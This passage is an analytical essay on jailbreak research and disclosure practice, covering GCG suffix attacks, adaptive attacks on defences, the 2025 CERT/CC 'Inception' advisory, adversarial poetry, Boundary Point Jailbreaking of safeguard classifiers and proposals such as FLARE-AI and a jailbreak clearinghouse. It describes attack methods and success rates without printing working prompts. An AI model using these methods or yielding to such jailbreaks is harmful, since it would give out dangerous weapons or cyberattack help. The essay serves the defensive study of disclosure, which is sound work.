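They used adaptive attacks, adjusting each one to the defence it targeted and using a lot of computing power to do so. They succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried against Circuit Breakers, a training method that Zou had helped to develop. A defence called MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections but let through 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded on every task.

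Nasr and colleagues blamed the way researchers had been testing defences. Defenders would download an existing attack such as GCG, run it without adapting it to their defence, and report that it failed. GCG was also a fairly weak attack, needing as many as 256,000 queries to produce one short suffix and often doing worse than a skilled person. The open code therefore created a problem unrelated to criminal use, because it gave defenders a convenient test and many of them mistook passing it for being secure. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their own methods, but argued that keeping them private would be more dangerous, since people would go on deploying defences that only looked strong.

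Another response is to keep the test secret so that developers can't prepare for it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the prompts, templates and code from everyone except authorised auditors and trusted researchers. When they tested eight open-weight models with known types of jailbreak, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The possible reasons Maple and colleagues suggest include real robustness, scoring errors and models not understanding the altered requests. With JailbreakBench, any reader could examine the prompts to try to find out which explanation was right.

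### How newer models fare

The 2023 transfer rates no longer describe commercial models. In 2024, JailbreakBench found that the attack succeeded only 4% of the time on GPT-4, although it used harder requests and stricter scoring than the 2023 tests. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 47%, which gives little sign that OpenAI had made that older model safer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) shows a similar gap between generations, with GCG succeeding about 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.

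The suffixes do no better in prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes computed on a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, against seven other models. They worked 25% to 36% of the time on some of the other Qwen models, but only 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On this evidence, GCG has largely stopped working across vendors. It can still be effective when an attacker computes the suffix on the target model itself, which anyone can do if the model is open-weight. *AnchorRep* reports a success rate of 77% on a Mistral model, though only 5% on Llama 3 8B.

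A model that resists GCG may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), one model used ordinary language to try to talk others into giving harmful answers. The attacking model succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and in one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models, but they show that these attacks sometimes work.

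*AgentDyn* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It tested prompt injections designed by hand to suit each scenario, and they still succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concluded that attacks now lag behind defences. This result and that of *The Attacker Moves Second* could easily both be right, because the studies differed in targets and effort. In the latter, Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked defences from research papers, with large computing budgets. All the commercial models in these tests have since had successors.

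### Was the attack bound to be found?

Zou and colleagues' own experiments provide the best evidence for their main argument. GCG is a small change to AutoPrompt, a method that other researchers published in 2020. When Zou and colleagues substituted AutoPrompt for GCG in their procedure, it succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, the same rate as GCG. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% and GCG on 84%. Someone else working on the same problem would probably have found a useful attack, even if it wasn't quite as good.

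But earlier in 2023, a capable group that included Carlini and Nasr had tried to break aligned language models with existing automated methods and reported that they couldn't do it reliably. Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had succeeded sooner. They guessed that earlier research had concentrated on fooling simple text classifiers, and that models worth attacking in this way had only just appeared. If they were right, someone else would probably have found the attack within months or a few years, since the whole field was now interested in chatbots. That is a much weaker claim than saying criminals would have had the attack that summer anyway.

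Discovery has since become easier. *Claudini* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to design attack algorithms of the same general kind. On a measure of error where lower is better, the original GCG averaged 4.43 and one of Claude's designs averaged 1.85. It therefore seems unlikely that such a method could stay secret for long today. The result isn't a clean test of independent discovery, though, because nearly three years of work on GCG and its variants had already been published.

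Releasing the code could have done harm even if discovery was inevitable, because a method is more dangerous when anybody can use it than when only a few expert teams can work it out. Willison (2023) tried one of the published suffixes on ChatGPT on the day of release, and it worked as described. Using it required no understanding of the method. But the companies soon blocked those strings, and making new ones took some programming and access to a fast processor. The code therefore mainly helped people who could run a research program but couldn't have written it.

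The GCG code did give people with modest skills and bad intentions an advantage. In JailbreakBench's 2024 tests, the most popular handmade jailbreak no longer worked on GPT-3.5 at all, probably because OpenAI had blocked it, while GCG suffixes still worked 47% of the time. But the advantage had been short-lived, because in October 2023 other researchers released PAIR, which uses one language model to write attacks on another in ordinary language. PAIR succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-3.5 with about 30 queries each, and it doesn't need any model's parameters. After that, these people had little reason to use GCG, so less harm can be attributed to the GCG code in particular. This doesn't justify publishing attack code in general, since PAIR's code was public too.

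None of the papers or news reports discussed here records anyone using the GCG code to cause harm. That is only weak evidence that nobody did, because none of them was meant to find misuse, and for commercial chatbots only the companies could see the suffixes in their users' prompts.

The stakes were also fairly low in 2023. One of HarmBench's authors searched Google for the answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found half of them. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to repeat what a search engine already provides adds little to what a criminal can do. Zou and colleagues were probably right that the immediate harm would be small, but that was as much because the models of the time were limited as because someone else could easily have found the attack. An equally obvious attack on a more capable model could do much more damage in the months before others worked it out.

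## The 2025 CERT/CC advisory on jailbreaks of eight AI services

In March 2025 CERT/CC began handling two jailbreaks under the procedure it uses for software flaws. David Kuszmar had reported "Inception", which disguises harmful requests as fiction, and Jacob Liddle had reported an unnamed jailbreak that mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones. Both worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. Unlike GCG, neither required code or access to a model's parameters.

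CERT/CC warned vendors privately over about five weeks and published its advisory on 25 April. This table gives the main entries in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025):

| Vendor (service) | Date of warning | Days before publication | Jailbreaks that worked | Vendor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
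| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Both | 27 March |
| Google (Gemini) | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 March | 50 | Both | None |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 18 March | 38 | Inception | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Both | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | No entry | Both | No entry |

Five vendors had slightly more than CERT/CC's standard 45 days' notice, but X had less than three weeks. CERT/CC doesn't explain the difference, which may just reflect how long it took to find the right contacts. Gentoo, one of the later vendors to hear of the DNS flaw in 2008, still had about a month.

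Since Microsoft has no entry, it is unclear whether anyone warned it. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, and CERT/CC may have thought it enough to tell OpenAI. But a company that puts someone else's model into its own product often adds its own instructions and filters, so a warning to Microsoft would have been useful too. Many companies now build products on other companies' models. According to AInauten News (2026), in autumn 2025 Kuszmar and a colleague got a character in the video game Fortnite to explain how to make napalm. Few people with a jailbreak to report would think of warning a games company.

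### A low rating and a single reply

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", even though they could produce instructions on weapons, drugs and malware. It thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services, and noted that attackers could hide their activity behind a legitimate chatbot. CERT/CC may decline reports of low severity, so it presumably took on the jailbreaks because they affected so many vendors.

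The advisory briefly describes each jailbreak but omits the prompts. CERT/CC's own guide covers this kind of limited disclosure, though omitting the prompts may have done little to protect anyone. Role-play jailbreaks had been common since "Do Anything Now", and someone with practice could probably have written a working version from the description.

An advisory on a software flaw normally lists the version customers should install. The "Solution" section of this one is a single sentence that gives users nothing to do. In it, CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The vendor entries further down don't support this. CERT/CC marked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks and noted that it had received no statement from any of them. Some may have told CERT/CC informally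 that they had made changes, but a reader still can't tell which services changed or whether the changes worked. In 2008, by contrast, anyone could test a name server for the DNS patch within days.

DeepSeek was the only vendor to provide a statement. The report it received had apparently included output that looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek replied that the model had made this material up, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

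DeepSeek was probably right about the leak, since models often invent such details when asked for them. It was also right that there was no faulty code for its engineers to find. But DeepSeek was arguing about what to call the problem, and it didn't deny that the jailbreak had made its model answer. CERT/CC nevertheless marked DeepSeek "Not Affected" by Inception, while listing it among the affected services earlier in the same document. For a software product, "not affected" means that the product doesn't contain the faulty code. If every vendor had replied as DeepSeek did, CERT/CC could have listed no affected vendors for an attack that worked on eight services.

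DeepSeek's distinction also overlooks the unusual part of the report, which is that eight services failed on almost the same wording. Any one chatbot can fail on an odd prompt, but a failure shared by eight most likely comes from something their developers have in common, which is why CERT/CC called the weakness "systemic". No single vendor was responsible for it, and the procedure gave none of them a strong reason to reply.

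### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Kuszmar (2026) described his work in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 14 July 2026. The article covers several jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models, and calls for slower deployment and more openness from developers. The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reports that there were seven, and that he had described them with colleagues from CERT. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude was vulnerable to two of them. Kuszmar reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

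A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) dates the listing to about 19 November 2026, nearly nineteen months after the advisory. Kuszmar says Anthropic didn't answer his emails, and he argues that even the crudest blocklist would have stopped the prompts. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied in public.

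This is one person's test, and iGuRu.gr doesn't report which version of Claude was tested or how often the prompts succeeded. Anthropic may also have fixed the problem in one model and then lost the fix in a later one. Software developers guard against this by keeping a test for every bug they fix and running all the tests before each release. An AI company could easily do the same with the prompts it receives. If Kuszmar is right, either Anthropic didn't do this for Inception or it decided that the answers weren't harmful enough to block. The second explanation is plausible, given CERT/CC's low rating and the number of harmless requests that a stricter filter would block. In that case, "resolved" meant only that Anthropic had finished with the report, and Kuszmar couldn't have known that without testing again.

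Futurism reports that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University tried a jailbreak that was more than seven months old, and it still worked on many of the leading chatbots. In 2023, the companies blocked the published GCG suffixes within weeks, while the press was covering them. Publicity may explain some of that speed, but an exact string of odd characters is also much easier to block than a story that users can reword.

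Vendors can take a long time to act on private reports about ordinary software too. Matthews reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Vendors had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This may be because vendors act when a flaw becomes public, as Schneier holds, or the firm may have published those five because the fixes were ready.

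### One form for many recipients

CERT/CC passed Kuszmar and Liddle's findings on to seven companies, but many people who find flaws don't know where to start. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers repeatedly asked them where to report. The researchers often had to report to several places, each with its own form and expectations. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, and one from MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains catalogues of security flaws, had 53. CERT/CC's form had between 23 and 29, of which 13 were compulsory. Of the twelve reporting systems Longpre and colleagues examined, only three let people report anonymously.

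Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system launched in July 2026. The finder first classifies the problem, for example by whether it has already caused harm. The form then shows only the questions that apply, up to 30, six of them compulsory. From the answers, the software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' systems can read. The finder can download the report and send it privately, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

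CERT/CC is one possible recipient of FLARE-AI reports, which go directly into its coordination process, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). As in 2025, CERT/CC then decides whether to accept the case, contacts the vendors, sets an embargo and writes the advisory. Two of FLARE-AI's designers work at CERT, and the team consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

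With a system like this in 2025, all the vendors could have received the report on the same day, instead of X waiting a month longer than OpenAI. The report would also have been more precise. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was, but the 2025 advisory named services such as "Claude" and "Gemini" without versions. Recording versions would make it easier to tell whether Kuszmar's prompts had worked on a model that Anthropic never fixed or on a later one.

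But the reports did reach six companies that then provided no statement, and a better form wouldn't have made them reply. FLARE-AI could even slow replies, because CERT/CC and the vendors will have more reports to read if reporting becomes much easier. Stanley's open-source projects were already overloaded with reports in April 2026, and people can use models to search for jailbreaks too.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

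Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave want to go further and set up an independent organisation to handle jailbreaks from the first report to publication. Both have experience reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, and says that companies listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

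Their clearinghouse would accept reports year-round from users and outside researchers, after checking their identities. It would grade each jailbreak on a scale all the leading developers helped write, with outside specialists judging whether the answers were really dangerous. At present each company does its own grading. The clearinghouse would then warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a reasonable fix. During the embargo it would help the companies share defences, for instance by hosting a shared set of examples for training their safeguard classifiers.

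After the embargo, the finder could publish and would receive credit and a payment from a fund financed by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers under a non-disclosure agreement, and let finders describe their work only in general terms. This is a form of staged release, in which the companies get everything immediately, governments are told during the embargo, and the public gets a general account later. By contrast, someone who reports a software vulnerability through CERT/CC is free to publish the exploit code when the embargo ends.

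This partly answers what should end an embargo when no complete fix is coming. If the prompts stay secret permanently, publication reveals much less to attackers, and the companies don't need a perfect defence by the publication date. But other researchers can't check the finding or test whether the attack still works. Kuszmar could try Inception again because he had written the prompts. The clearinghouse's own staff would have to repeat such tests after each new model came out, or its figures for time to fix would depend on what the companies reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would run these tests.

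They also write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, which is more optimistic than the 2025 case would suggest. That may be true when a company makes the effort. But one of the writers was also involved in research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If there are that many, an embargo on any one jailbreak protects little, because an attacker can find another. The clearinghouse would then be most useful for collecting examples to train defences against many jailbreaks at once, and for publishing the figures.

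FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, while the clearinghouse would check finders' identities, partly because they would hold dangerous prompts and expect payment. But testing for harmful answers generally breaks the companies' usage policies, and a safe harbour written for software flaws may not cover it. So some finders would probably prefer to stay anonymous and go without payment, or post their jailbreak on social media instead.

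### What the companies already share

Companies can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement that lets members exchange jailbreak data and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to do so routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

Very little is known about how often the members use the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to use it heavily and to publish figures on its use, which suggests that no such figures were public in August 2026. The companies may be using it without saying so, since they have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks they haven't yet stopped. They might also be franker with each other in private than with a body that publishes how long each fix took.

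An agreement of this kind can get a warning to a rival quickly. Unlike an advisory, though, it doesn't give the finder credit or a publication date, and it provides no way to warn users that a product they rely on has a problem. It also doesn't reach vendors outside the forum, and a finder who has told one member can't assume that the others will hear of it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, jailbreaks reported through the companies' bounty programmes don't automatically reach every affected company, and the non-disclosure agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may tell the others.

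### Liability, leaks and absent vendors

Companies may have a legal reason not to answer reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help prove negligence. An unanswered email leaves less of a record than one that an engineer has investigated and graded. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, though the company retreated after a public backlash.

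That evidence is indirect. It shows that OpenAI cared about liability for disasters, but does little to explain why xAI left one email unanswered or why six companies gave CERT/CC no statement in 2025. Busy staff and badly chosen email addresses would explain both just as well. If the theory is right, though, a clearinghouse would change the incentive in two opposite ways. It would create a dated record that a company had received a warning, which a cautious lawyer would want to avoid. But the record would exist whether or not the company replied, so ignoring the report would no longer protect the company, and a prompt fix would look much better in court than silence.

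A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, some unfixed, and the answers the specialists had judged most dangerous. A break-in could therefore expose the whole industry rather than one company's products. The shared examples for training classifiers would also be valuable to attackers, so every company that received them would need to guard its copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose secure hosting but don't discuss what a leak would do.

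The attacks are already in the companies' inboxes and on the finders' computers, so a central store would add to an existing risk. Its designers could limit what it holds by deleting prompts once the companies had them, or by keeping only a description and the finder's contact details. FLARE-AI's download option goes furthest, since it stores nothing. But a body that deletes the prompts can't test later models against them, which would be a serious loss given Kuszmar's experience with Inception. Warning governments as well as companies further raises the risk of a leak, which chipmakers probably feared when they kept Meltdown and Spectre from US officials in 2017.

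The hardest objection to answer is that participation is voluntary. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting software flaws. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack or to learn whether anyone had read the report. They concede that FLARE-AI also depends on companies choosing to engage. Their clearinghouse would need the companies' money as well, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

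When a software vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC publishes anyway. It did the same with the jailbreaks in 2025, and the only consequence for six companies was the word "Unknown" beside their names. Publishing the prompts would have put more pressure on them, but it would also have exposed the users of any company still working on a defence. A coordinator can threaten publication fairly safely when only one vendor's customers are at risk, but when the same prompt works on eight services, it can't carry out the threat against one without harming the other seven.

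## Attacks announced but partly withheld, 2024 to 2026

CERT/CC announced the Inception attack without publishing its prompts. Other finders have also announced attacks while keeping back what someone would need to run them. They have differed widely in whom they warned, how long they waited and what they withheld.

In 2024 Anthropic temporarily withheld many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept and that worked on other companies' models as well as its own. It told university researchers and rival developers about the attack in confidence, then published the method in April. Anthropic expected others to find such a simple attack soon, if they hadn't already, and wanted developers to work on defences before models could do much worse harm. The decision was easier because Anthropic was both the finder and an affected vendor. It could test fixes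 on its own models before publishing, whereas an outside researcher has to wait for a company to say whether it has fixed anything. One of Anthropic's fixes cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

### Adversarial poetry

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer a harmful request if it is written as verse. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian and tried each one once on 25 models from nine companies. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time overall, with GPT-5 nano giving none and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving them to all 20 poems.

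The group then had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. It rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's.

The paper describes the idea and gives the success rate for each model and each type of request. It leaves out the 20 poems but prints a harmless one about baking a cake to show what they were like. Bisconti told *The Guardian* that the group had notified all the companies before publishing and offered them its data, and that only Anthropic had answered.

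Withholding the poems probably protected little. Anyone who reads the paper's title knows how the attack works, and using it takes no programming or special access. By December another researcher had taken up the idea in Portuguese. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) quotes a press description of the attack as usable by anyone who can write simple verses. Machine-written verses also worked fairly often, so the attack didn't require skill at poetry, although the machine rewriting relied partly on the withheld material. The 20 tested poems would still have been more useful than the idea alone to someone who only wanted to copy and paste.

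### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more to withhold. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for text that gets harmful requests past safeguard classifiers. In November 2025 the search succeeded against the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI used to block help with biological weapons. The researchers ran a separate search against each company's classifier, so the method worked across vendors, but any one piece of text may not have.

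When AISI published the work on 17 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had known about it for at least six weeks. Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help and, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, developed defences aimed specifically at it. Davies and colleagues thank Anthropic in the paper for sharing early findings from its work on defences. AISI got far more cooperation than the other finders discussed here, which isn't surprising, since it had been testing the companies' safeguards for two years and neither company could easily ignore a government body.

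AISI published the central idea, the results and an outline of the method. It withheld the code, the attack text, the refinements that made the search faster and more stable, and the handmade jailbreaks it had used alongside the search. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time is unlikely to stop this kind of attack, but the search needs hundreds of thousands of requests, and the classifier flags many of them. AISI therefore advises defenders to use batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. AISI ran its searches on accounts exempt from bans. The companies would probably have banned an ordinary user long before the search finished.

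Davies and colleagues give several reasons for publishing. The weakness comes from how classifiers work, so no company can patch it permanently, and people who defend other kinds of AI systems need to know about it too. They also think the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar, and that telling defenders about batch-level monitoring is worth the small extra risk of informing attackers.

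The claim about sophisticated attackers is hard to check, and Zou and colleagues made much the same argument for releasing GCG. But Davies and colleagues write that the attack took months to research and develop. If the idea is easy to think of and the engineering is hard, it makes sense to publish the idea and withhold the engineering, which is roughly what they did.

AISI also tested whether withholding details worked. It watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's assistance. This is unusually good evidence, because finders usually just assert that their redactions are enough. It would be stronger if AISI had reported how many engineers took part and how long they tried, because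 a determined group might keep going for months.

### A template described without its text

Rich Barton-Cooper nearly published a jailbreak by accident. In the summer of 2025 he was building research software to help detect misbehaving AI agents, and he planned to release the code. On 9 September he realised that a prompt in it could be turned into a universal jailbreak. He had a reliable version for one model in two or three hours. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, without adapting it to any of them. He began reporting it to the companies that month.

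He later tested the template on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. He counted an answer as a success only when another model gave it the highest score for being specific and useful. On the nine weakest models, the template succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers from Google's and xAI's models. Some were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the biologist judged that they still gave extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous subjects.

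Some companies fixed the problem, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave harmful answers in every category tested. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had answered almost everything, but its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, mostly blocked the requests before answering. xAI had sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's email, yet its models, which were among the easiest to jailbreak in autumn 2025, later resisted the template most of the time.

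Nobody has confirmed whether xAI acted on the report. New models have often been more resistant than old ones anyway, and a company that had never heard of the template could have stopped it with a better classifier. So a finder can't easily tell from later tests whether reporting helped, but a short reply from the company would tell them.

About a year after finding the template, Barton-Cooper published the results and a general description. He sent the full text to the affected companies he could reach and offered it to any others that contacted him. Government AI safety institutes and affected companies can also ask for a fuller written account by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

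He was unsure how much he could safely say. The description might help someone rebuild the template, and a list of the weakest models would show attackers which ones to try. He decided the danger lay mainly in the exact text, because everything that went into it had already appeared in published research. He also thought developers and the public should know how badly some current models did. The list is harder to justify, since attackers can use it immediately. But without it, readers would have learned only that some unnamed products were unsafe, and the companies that had ignored him would have had little reason to change.

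### Pliny the Liberator

The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator was known for publishing jailbreaks immediately. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak on social media within about a day. According to Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found and reported new risks in those models. Reporting the jailbreak privately would have had some benefit, though less than for a model that OpenAI could still update. In July 2026, Pliny withheld a jailbreak. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month, it disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in the model, often within hours. AISI had privileged access, so ordinary attackers may not be as fast. Still, if a skilled team can find such attacks that quickly, withholding one jailbreak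 mainly delays people who couldn't have found one themselves.

### Redaction and tiers of access

Removing the attack text from a paper stops someone who can only copy and paste, but does little against someone who understands the idea and is willing to experiment. Removing code and engineering details slows down a capable programmer. Removing the model's harmful answers keeps the paper from becoming a source of dangerous information, but doesn't protect the model. This matters most when the answers concern something like a chemical weapon.

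A good redaction also lets readers see what is missing. Barton-Cooper marked each removal and said what kind of material it was. Davies and colleagues listed the kinds of detail they had left out. Readers can then judge how much of the argument depends on the missing parts, and a company that needs them knows what to ask for.

Tiered access gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Biologists face a similar problem with AI tools that can help design medicines or dangerous viruses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, proposed a system for these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The system sorts tools by risk, sets criteria for legitimate users, and recommends ways to verify their identities. NTI argues that controlling access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool.

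That last advantage mostly disappears with a jailbreak. The owner of a biological tool can run it on a server, record what each user does and cut off anyone who misuses it. A jailbreak is often a page of text, and the finder can't take it back or see where it goes after emailing it to someone. The finder could regain some control by running the attack on other people's behalf. A researcher testing a defence would submit the defended model and receive only the score. MLCommons does something close to this with its restricted jailbreak benchmark.

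Checking identities is also hard for one person. Barton-Cooper can read a request form and write to the organisation named on it, but he has no staff to investigate applicants. Limiting the fuller account to companies and government institutes makes his job manageable, because few organisations qualify and most are easy to contact, but it excludes university researchers, who produce much of the published work on defences.

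### Committing to withheld data

A cryptographic commitment lets a finder keep a file secret now and prove later what was in it. The finder takes the file *m* and a long random number *r*, and puts them both through a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The finder publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* private. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from *c*. Later the finder gives *r* and *m* to a reviewer in confidence, and the reviewer repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published *c*, the file is unchanged. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, finding two files that give the same *c* would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

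The random number *r* prevents guessing. Without *r* in the hash, an attacker who had narrowed a secret prompt to a million likely versions could hash all of them in about a second and see which one matched. With a 256-bit *r*, each guess would also need the correct value of *r*.

A finder can also commit to many records at once and reveal them separately. The finder hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. Proving that any one record belonged to an original set of 179 test requests, like Barton-Cooper's, would then take only eight further hashes. A reviewer could pick ten records at random and check them without seeing the rest.

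Finders often wait months before publishing an attack, and someone else may publish the same one in the meantime. A dated commitment shows who had it first, so a finder no longer has to publish early to get credit. In the dispute over Inception, if Kuszmar had published a commitment in 2025, a neutral tester could have confirmed that the prompts he tried on Claude in 2026 were exactly the ones he had reported.

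But a commitment only proves that nobody has changed the file, which may have been misleading from the start. A finder could try 500 prompts and commit to only the 20 that worked best. Bisconti and colleagues call their poems "curated" and in one place the "top 20", which suggests that they chose the poems from a larger set. If they chose the poems that worked best, 62% overstates how often a typical harmful poem succeeds. Committing to all the poems before testing any would have ruled this out.

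A commitment also can't show that a model gave the answers in the file. To check, the reviewer has to run the prompts again, and by then the vendor may have retired the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Barton-Cooper had finished testing it. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone with a copy can repeat the test years later.

### Can anyone check a redacted result?

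Chao and colleagues had complained about papers that withheld their prompts, and the inconsistent figures in the poetry paper show why this matters. Its text puts the poems' success rate on Claude models at 45% to 55%, but its table gives 10%, 35% and 45%. It says in one place that verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to three times and in another by up to 18 times, while the overall figures imply about five.

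These mistakes don't threaten the main result, and a careful reader can find them. But readers can't check whether each poem still asked for the same thing as the plain request, or whether the request was as harmful as it was labeled. The scoring was more open. The group used three open-weight models as judges so that others could repeat that part, and people checked a sample of 600 answers. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, which is a minor weakness.

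Boundary Point Jailbreaking is a strong counterexample to the objection. Two companies reproduced the attack on their own systems, although both had a commercial interest in showing that it didn't work. Anthropic also confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Confirmation from vendors who would prefer the attack to fail is more convincing than public code that nobody has run.

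This kind of confirmation depends on vendors' cooperation, so Barton-Cooper couldn't expect it from the companies that didn't answer him. Withholding details doesn't necessarily keep work out of academic venues. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* on its 2026 site, even though the code and attack text have not been released.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) puts reproducibility first. The researchers reported their attack to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. By June the paper was public, and they were providing a database of prompt templates so that others could audit and repeat the work. That gave the four companies more than four months, roughly three times CERT/CC's standard limit. But the paper describes the disclosure process as still under way at submission,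 and it doesn't report that any company had fixed the problem.

They argue that defenders need the templates to understand how the attack gets past filters. The four companies already had technical reports, so the public release mainly helps other vendors, university researchers, and anyone who wants to use the attack. Giving the templates only to vetted researchers would have served most of the same people with less risk, but someone would have had to vet them.

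### Is a description enough to rebuild the attack?

Whether withholding part of an attack helps depends mostly on how much of the attack is in the idea. For adversarial poetry, the idea is nearly the whole attack. For Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a skilled engineer who knew the idea still had weeks of work to do. Barton-Cooper's template is somewhere in between. He made it in only hours, but he built on months of work on related software, and his description doesn't say how the parts fit together.

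These estimates may not last, because people can now ask an AI agent to do the rebuilding. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026), AISI announced a test, built with SecureBio, of how well coding agents can recreate a biological tool when its developers have published only part of the details. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on keeping a tool closed. The same concern applies to attack code. Experiments like the one AISI ran with its engineers would need repeating with each new generation of agents, because a redaction that was adequate in February might not be by the end of the year.

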